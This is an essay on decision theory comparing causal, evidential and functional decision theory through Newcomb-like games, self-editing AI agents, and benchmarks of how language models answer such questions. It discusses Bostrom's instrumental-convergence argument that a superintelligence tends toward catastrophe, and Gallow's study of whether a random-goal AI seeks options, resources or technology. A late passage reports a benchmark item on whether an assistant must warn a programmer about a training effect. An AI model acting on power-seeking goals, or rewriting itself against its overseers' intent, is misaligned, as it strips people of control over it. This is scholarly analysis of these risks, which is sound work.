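Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests treating the dispute as a question about experimental design. If an experimenter changes the agent's act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, she will find that taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more. She could instead change the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond, in which case she will find that agents with a one-boxing theory tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so one can favour one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning.

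Someone who builds an AI agent is in the position of the second experimenter. Suppose a company will send a program to play the envelope game 1,000 times, and the bot will inspect the program first. A program that takes X will win about $10,000, and one that takes Y will win $20,000. The designer's decision affects the predictions, so CDT itself recommends writing the program that takes Y. Gallow's rule does too, because writing that program creates $10 more per game than writing the other. In *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow makes a related point about orthodox CDT, which ignores what a present option indicates about things beyond your control but takes such correlations into account when evaluating an option you will have later.

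The designer therefore has no reason to build Gallow's measure into a program for this game. She might have one if the bot based its predictions on something other than the program, such as the company's name. If it predicted that every program from this company would take Y, X would usually contain $100 and the program should take it. But FDT would also recommend X in that case, and so would EDT if the program had information about how the bot made its predictions. Neither version of the game favours Gallow's measure over FDT. This doesn't refute Gallow's claim about which envelope it is rational to take once the prediction has been made, but a designer can accept that claim and still write a program that violates it.

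### Games in which EDT does worse

A designer who cares about earnings would not choose EDT either. Wells accepts that wealth can be evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and describes a game that meets this condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor predicts whether you will pay, and sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects you to take it for free. He turns it off if the box holds the bill and he expects you to pay. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. You may look at the light before you choose, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

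Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. A follower of EDT reasons that if she pays, the predictor expected it, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is one chance in three that it holds the bill, and her expected gain is about $2,667, so she pays. She also pays if the light is off, because that reduces her expected loss from $4,000 to about $3,667. Before looking, however, she regards paying for the box as a waste of money. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A follower of Gallow's rule gains the same amount, since taking the box for free is $3,000 better whatever it holds.

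The follower of EDT could avoid the loss by binding herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that followers of CDT do well without this ability, so its absence cannot explain why followers of EDT do worse. Ahmed raises another objection, that the two agents begin with different evidence because each knows which theory she will follow later. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) answers that players in Newcomb's Problem differ in the same way, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If this difference in evidence makes the comparison unfair, the original argument for EDT fails as well.

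Weatherson's own game avoids the difficulty. You see how a fair coin has landed and announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who has already predicted your strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If he has learned nothing, or if you have surprised him, he guesses at random. Your payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say Up | 40 | 400 |
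| Heads, you say Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, a follower of EDT says Down. The demon will have predicted this, so he guesses tails and she gets 44, whereas Up would bring her 34 on average. Over many games she averages 42. Gallow's rule recommends Up after tails because Up offers the larger improvement over the alternative. If the demon predicted Up, saying Up gets the player 34 rather than 22, an improvement of 12. If he predicted Down, saying Down gets her 44 rather than 40, an improvement of only 4. A follower of Gallow's rule always says Up, so the demon always guesses at random, and she averages 127.

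Weatherson does not take this as evidence for Gallow's theory. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the follower of EDT would be richer, but the size of that prize is irrelevant to the only choice on which the theories disagree, because nobody can win it after tails. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot coherently argue for it on the grounds that its followers end up richer. Under both EDT and Gallow's theory, an act is evaluated only by what can still happen, whereas average earnings measure how good it would have been to adopt a theory at the start. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of a theory like FDT, which does not evaluate acts in this way, can use the argument.

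Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks nobody can use the argument that one-boxers end up richer without begging the question. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. We learn something about rationality only by comparing people who face the same choice, and the theories differ on what counts as the same choice. Ahmed compares people who have the same information. Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same, and among those people two-boxers always do better.

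Advocates of FDT compare the earnings of an even wider range of players. Their theory recommends taking one box even when both boxes are transparent. Its followers usually see a million and leave the $1,000, while followers of EDT and CDT usually see an empty box and take the $1,000. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe uses such a case against Erica. Their friend Fred saw a million and left the $1,000, and Erica agrees that he was wrong, although he ended up richer than she did. An advocate of FDT can say that Fred was right. But the same reasoning can require leaving the $1,000 even when you can see that there is no million, and Gallow notes that Greene defends doing so. A designer can accept that loss more easily than the agent who bears it, because she knows, or can estimate, which games her program will play and can compare average earnings without deciding which players face the same choice.

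### Can a choice take credit for a prediction?

At the end of the dialogue, Erica claims that she won millions over the long run because she left the $1,000 behind. Chloe replies that the bot could have made all its predictions before the first game, in which case nothing Erica did could have changed them. Erica admits that her choices did not cause the predictions, but she thinks it is enough that her choices are evidence of what the bot predicted. The two friends end the discussion there.

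FDT offers a different reason to give Erica credit, which is that the prediction and the choice both depend on the output of her decision procedure. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that FDT can therefore recommend one box without managing the news as EDT does. The dispute with Gallow is now about whether the million would still have been there if Erica had taken both boxes. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that the founders of CDT all endorsed theories based on counterfactuals of this kind, though they interpreted the counterfactuals differently.

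These counterfactuals are puzzling if the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together settle everything you do. You could then have chosen differently only if a law had been violated or the initial state had been different. Gallow shows in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that either answer can lead CDT to recommend the worse of two bets. Suppose you are certain that no law of nature is ever violated. Bet A pays $10 if no law is violated and nothing if one is. Bet B pays $1 if no law is violated and $11 if one is. A is obviously the better bet. But if a different choice would have required a violation, then someone who takes A must think that B would have paid $11, and someone who takes B must think that A would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends B. A similar bet on the initial state raises the same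 problem for the other answer.

Gallow's solution uses causal models, which represent how some variables influence others. To find out what would have happened if you had chosen B, you change the variable for your choice and hold fixed every variable that your choice does not influence. Your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial state. So if you had chosen B, no law would have been violated, and the initial state would have been the same. But Gallow's account does not allow you to infer from these two claims that both things would have been true together.

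The same method also applies to prediction, although Gallow does not apply it to FDT. If a predictor ran a deterministic program's code yesterday, the program's choice today has no influence on that run. By this method, the prediction would therefore have been the same if the program had chosen differently. FDT instead supposes that the output changes in both runs. Both suppositions are impossible given the code and the input, so determinism alone does not favour either approach.

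In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz objects to Gallow's refusal to combine the two claims. Suppose you are certain about both the laws and the initial state. One deal pays you $1 if no law is violated and costs you $1 otherwise, and a second deal does the same for the initial state. On Gallow's account, you should accept each deal. But the account yields no recommendation about a single deal that combines their payoffs, because no correct model can include all three of your choice, the laws and the initial state. Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept the two deals separately but not the equivalent package.

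Gallow replied beneath the post that this was a nice argument, but remained undecided. He pointed out that it can be reasonable to bet that a coin won't land heads, or to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will do neither. Schwarz answered that a larger model would not help, because if it included all three variables, changing your choice would have to change the initial state, violate a law or produce a contradiction.

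This objection does not directly affect Newcomb's Problem. A model of that problem needs to include only the choice, the prediction and the payoff, and the choice and the prediction can vary independently. Gallow can therefore deny Erica credit for the million without resolving the puzzle about determinism. But an advocate of FDT will object that the model represents only causal influence.

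## Pay for Ignorance: agents that plan ahead or rewrite themselves

Erica and Chloe each make a single choice. An agent who faces several choices in a row also has to consider what she will do later, and a program may be able to change its later choices by editing its own code. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a game of this kind called Pay for Ignorance. The player is Sia, an imaginary superintelligent AI who wants only paperclips. Yesterday the organisers analysed her program and predicted how she would play. Their predictions are never wrong, and Sia knows this.

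1. At stage 1, Sia may hand over 90 paperclips or nothing. If she hands over nothing, the organisers tell her their prediction. If she pays, they keep it from her.
2. At stage 2, she may hand over 1 paperclip or nothing. If the organisers predicted that she would hand over this one, they have already given her 100.

| | Predicted she would pay the 1 | Predicted she would not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 90, then pay 1 | 9 | −91 |
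| Pay 90, then pay nothing | 10 | −90 |
| Pay nothing, then pay 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Pay nothing at either stage | 100 | 0 |

Suppose Sia follows EDT. If she reaches stage 2 without knowing the prediction, she pays the 1 paperclip, because she would learn from paying that she has the 100. If she knows the prediction, she would learn nothing more about the 100 from paying, so she keeps her paperclip.

What she should do at stage 1 depends on how rational agents plan. The orthodox view is sophisticated choice, which requires her to predict what she will choose later and treat that choice as fixed when deciding now. She foresees that if she hears the prediction, she will refuse to pay the 1 paperclip, so the organisers will have predicted a refusal and she will end with 0. If she pays for ignorance, she will then pay the 1 paperclip and end with 9. She therefore pays 90 paperclips to avoid learning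 what was predicted.

The alternative is resolute choice, in which she picks the best overall plan and keeps to it even when a later step no longer looks best. Her best plan is to keep the 90 and pay the 1, which leaves her with 99. An evidentialist (a follower of EDT) who can commit her later self to a plan behaves in the same way. But a resolute evidentialist needs the chance to plan beforehand. If she started at stage 2 already knowing the prediction, she would keep her paperclip.

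In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow counts a similar payment against EDT. An evidentialist is choosing between two boxes for an orphan named Oliver. If a 90% reliable predictor expected her to take box L, then L holds $100 and M holds $110. If the predictor expected her to take M, then L is empty and M holds $10. Oliver can see inside both boxes and begs her to take M. She would rather let the producers take $60 from him than let him tell her what he sees, because hearing it would lead her to take M. She can reply that Oliver averages $30 when she silences him and only $20 when she listens, but he can see that M holds $10 more than L, and her only aim is to benefit him.

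### Binding yourself after the prediction

Gallow remarks that one could explain sophisticated and resolute choice equally well with a causalist, a follower of CDT. That would take a different game, because in this one a causalist Sia is 1 paperclip better off at stage 2 if she refuses to pay, whatever the prediction and whether or not she knows it. Ignorance is therefore worth nothing to her. She pays at neither stage. The organisers foresaw this and gave her nothing, so she ends with 0. Being able to bind herself at stage 1 doesn't help. The organisers read her program yesterday, so by her reckoning a commitment to pay would only lose her a paperclip. MIN gives the same advice as orthodox CDT.

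A follower of FDT ends with 99, again by calculation, without having to bind herself. If her decision procedure pays the 1 paperclip whichever prediction she hears, the organisers can be right only by predicting that she will pay. Unlike the resolute evidentialist, she would also pay if she first entered the game at stage 2. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares explains the reasoning behind such verdicts without claiming that he personally can control the past. On his account, the predictor in Newcomb's Problem examined an algorithm that Soares, as a person, is "wrapped around", and the box is full because that algorithm takes one box.

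Alignment researchers often claim that a CDT agent with access to her own code would rewrite herself to follow a different decision theory. This is correct if she does so before the prediction is made. Suppose Sia can edit her program on Monday, the organisers read it on Tuesday to make their prediction, and she plays the game on Wednesday. She acts before the prediction, as the designer of a program for the envelope game does, so CDT tells her to add an instruction to pay the 1 paperclip. She then ends with 99 paperclips instead of 0, so she would give up almost 99 for the chance to edit her program.

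But CDT gives her no reason to make the instruction general. If other organisers read her program on Sunday, her Monday edit cannot affect what they predicted. By her own standards, the best edit is to pay if the organisers read her program after the edit and refuse if they read it before. She would then win 99 in one game and 0 in the other, whereas a follower of FDT would win 99 in both. Sia also still defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of herself made before the edit, because the edit has no influence on that copy.

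### Paying to change your mind

In some games a causalist does gain by binding herself, even though the predictor has finished his work. *Escaping the Cycle* describes one, Utility Cycle. You take one of three boxes, and a predictor has filled them as follows:

| | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | nothing | $100 | a bill for $100 |
| Predicted B | a bill for $100 | nothing | $100 |
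| Predicted C | $100 | a bill for $100 | nothing |

The predictor is right 80% of the time, and when he is wrong he is equally likely to have predicted either of the other boxes. Suppose that you may take only A or B, and let *a* be your probability of taking A. The utility of A is $70*a* − $70 and that of B is $70*a*, so B is better by $70 whatever *a* is. This choice is stable, and under both orthodox CDT and Gallow's theory, you should take B. By the same reasoning, you should take C if the choice is between B and C, and A if it is between C and A.

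Now suppose an assistant fetches the box for you, and the prediction is about which box she will finally take. You ask for A. She offers to switch to B for $60 and removes C as an option. Even after the fee, switching looks $10 better than keeping A, so you pay. If you had asked for B, she would have offered C, and if you had asked for C, she would have offered A. You pay every time, even if you knew about the offer in advance. The boxes themselves average $0, so you lose an average of $60 a game. You could have had the same box for free by asking for it first and refusing to switch.

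You will also pay $60 to change the order in which the boxes come up. If someone offers you A first, you know that refusing it would leave you with B and C, and that you would then take C. You prefer A to C, so you accept A. If someone offers you B first, you know that refusing it would lead you to A. B looks $70 better than A, so you accept B, and you will pay $60 to have B come first. Gallow calls this game Pay or A. A follower of EDT expects $0 from each box, so she never pays, and neither does a follower of FDT if the predictor models her decision procedure.

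These choices seem to violate a principle known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A diner who orders steak when the menu is steak or chicken, then switches to chicken on hearing that there is also fish, looks irrational. In Utility Cycle, each box is the wrong choice in one of the pairs, yet at least one of them must be permissible when all three are available. (MIN permits all three, since the reasons in the circle are equally strong.)

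Gallow answers that C is relevant, so the choice between A and B is not part of the choice among all three. Adding C gives you a new reason to prefer A to B, namely that A is better than C and C is better than B. In general, a new option is relevant if it creates a circle of preferences that includes the old options. Gallow compares a guest who chooses soda over beer at her boss's house but takes the beer if whisky is also on offer, because the whisky changes what people would infer about her from the beer. The comparison is imperfect because the whisky changes the consequences of ordering beer, while box C changes neither the contents of A and B nor the predictor's reliability. The new reason exists only for someone who already accepts the preferences that form the circle.

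Gallow concedes that no definition of relevance will prevent the $60 loss. The causalist also can't give her usual excuse that the predictor left her less money, because a player who was indifferent between the boxes would break even with the same boxes in front of her. Gallow calls the loss an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Your earlier and later selves each choose rationally but together lose money, like villagers who each graze one more cow and together ruin the pasture. Gallow therefore gives up Wells's argument against EDT from the game with the light, because if losing money through a series of choices is a sign of irrationality, Pay or A shows that causalists are irrational too.

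A causalist who could bind herself at the start of Pay or A would keep her $60, refuse A and take B. She could prevent the loss there because it comes from what she will do later, whereas in Pay for Ignorance it comes from what the organisers did yesterday. Utility Cycle is therefore much less of a threat than Pay for Ignorance to a program that can easily commit itself. Rothfus argues in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) that trouble of this kind is widespread. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the assumptions used to argue that EDT and CDT are inconsistent over time also imply that every theory meeting two attractive conditions is inconsistent in the same way.

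### Agents that know the outcome

Sia's organisers infer her choice from her program. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow instead considers an agent who learns about the future from an oracle, where the future events themselves cause the oracle's testimony. Several philosophers think this makes special trouble for CDT, but Gallow thinks it raises only familiar problems.

For example, you are offered a bet on a fair coin, winning $100 on heads and losing $50 on tails, and the oracle tells you it will land tails. A version of CDT that used the 50% chance of heads would recommend a bet you know you would lose. Gallow's version holds fixed how the coin lands, since betting does not influence it, so it recommends not betting.

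A harder case involves a pauper going into battle. Armour would cost him his life savings and raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Survival is worth 10 to him and his savings 1. Orthodox CDT is unstable here, and tells him to buy the armour only if he is already more than 20% confident that he will. Gallow does not give MIN's verdict, but it follows from the numbers:

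Buying: 10 − 2 = 8

Not buying: 11 − 9 = 2

If the pauper buys the armour, he survives with a value of 10, and going without would have had an expected value of only 2. If he doesn't buy it, he survives with his savings, worth 11, and buying would have had an expected value of 9. MIN therefore recommends buying. EDT recommends not buying, since he will survive either way and 11 is more than 10. As in the envelope game, MIN recommends the act after which the agent can expect to have less. Gallow would warn the pauper against fatalism, because the oracle's saying that he will survive doesn't mean he would survive whatever he did, and if he buys the armour, it very probably saves his life.

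Deliberating about a choice can make you lose your foreknowledge of it. If you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that you will take the $1, Gallow advises taking the $100. As you see yourself taking it, you should become confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered what she said. An agent should not treat a forecast of her own choice as a reason to make that choice.

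### Does the theory change what Sia is likely to do?

Gallow wrote *Instrumental Divergence* to test the thesis of instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used to argue that the default result of building a superintelligence is catastrophe. Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asks which acts they would favour. She ranks acts by their expected utility:

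EU(A) = Σ P<sub>A</sub>(W) × D(W)

Each W is a complete way the world could be, D(W) is how well W satisfies her desires, and P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that she does A. Gallow notes that CDT, EDT and FDT all have this form and differ only in their interpretation of the supposition, so the proofs cover all three.

Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When she has three or more to choose from and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The theories can differ on which acts those are, because they differ on P<sub>A</sub>.

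Sia also tends to keep later choices open, whether she is resolute or sophisticated. Suppose she is offered one prize a day for five days, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. A resolute Sia has five plans, only one of which takes the first prize. A sophisticated Sia takes the first prize only if she likes it more than her favourite among the other four. If all five are equally likely to be her favourite, she has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day in both cases, though Gallow warns that the tendency need not be equally strong in both kinds of agent in general.

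MIN does not have this form, because it compares what an act brings about with what an alternative would have brought about. The result about two acts still holds for MIN by symmetry, because any set of desires Sia might have is as likely as its reverse. Reversing the desires reverses every reason to prefer one act to another without changing its strength, so MIN reverses the whole ranking. The result about leaving less to chance would need a separate proof.

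Jeremy Gillen called the Newcomb-like game in this argument a distraction, saying that instrumental convergence would appear whatever decision theory the agent used. He was commenting on Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), a draft of the paper on the Alignment Forum. Gallow replied that he had used the game only to explain the difference between sophisticated and resolute choice. That difference matters to the proofs because a resolute agent chooses once among whole plans, while a sophisticated agent makes a series of separate choices.

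Gillen accepted the explanation in a follow-up in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, but raised a better objection. Two particular plans of a million steps may be equally likely to suit random desires, yet nearly all the best plans may begin by improving technology. Gallow had already acknowledged that more plans pass through an act that opens up options, but that those plans are less predictable. Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger in Gillen's example. Neither side's argument depends on choosing between CDT, EDT and FDT. That choice determines what Sia does when someone has predicted her, but it does little to settle whether she will seek technology or resources.

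### How language models answer

Researchers have begun to measure how existing AI systems answer Newcomb-like questions. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of such questions, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 407 questions with correct answers and 130 that probe a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a question much like Pay for Ignorance. The question is whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before playing Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes.

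*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) recounts the 2024 study's finding that more capable models were more likely to take one box. It also reports that seven leading models, tested on Newcomb's Problem in early 2026, all took one box. Six of them also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six chose to smoke. Together, these answers fit FDT better than the standard reading of EDT.

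A further test casts doubt on that reading. The author cut the million to $1,001 and left the sure prize at $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so EDT and FDT, like CDT, recommend taking both. DeepSeek's model and Grok both did this calculation. DeepSeek's model switched to taking both boxes, but Grok still took one, which none of the three theories recommends at that accuracy. The test was informal, and small changes in wording altered the models' stated confidence.

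The attitude questions also have problems. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will train an agent to behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could give it without accepting CDT.

Training can also move a model towards CDT, whereas a causalist agent who rewrites herself before a prediction moves away from it. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Like CDT, this scoring rule holds the other copies' choices fixed. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating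 against any given answer, so the training rewarded defection, even though a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and 2 moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 trials. The researchers chose a simple setting where the effect would be easy to produce, and they have no good estimate of how large it would be when training commercial models.
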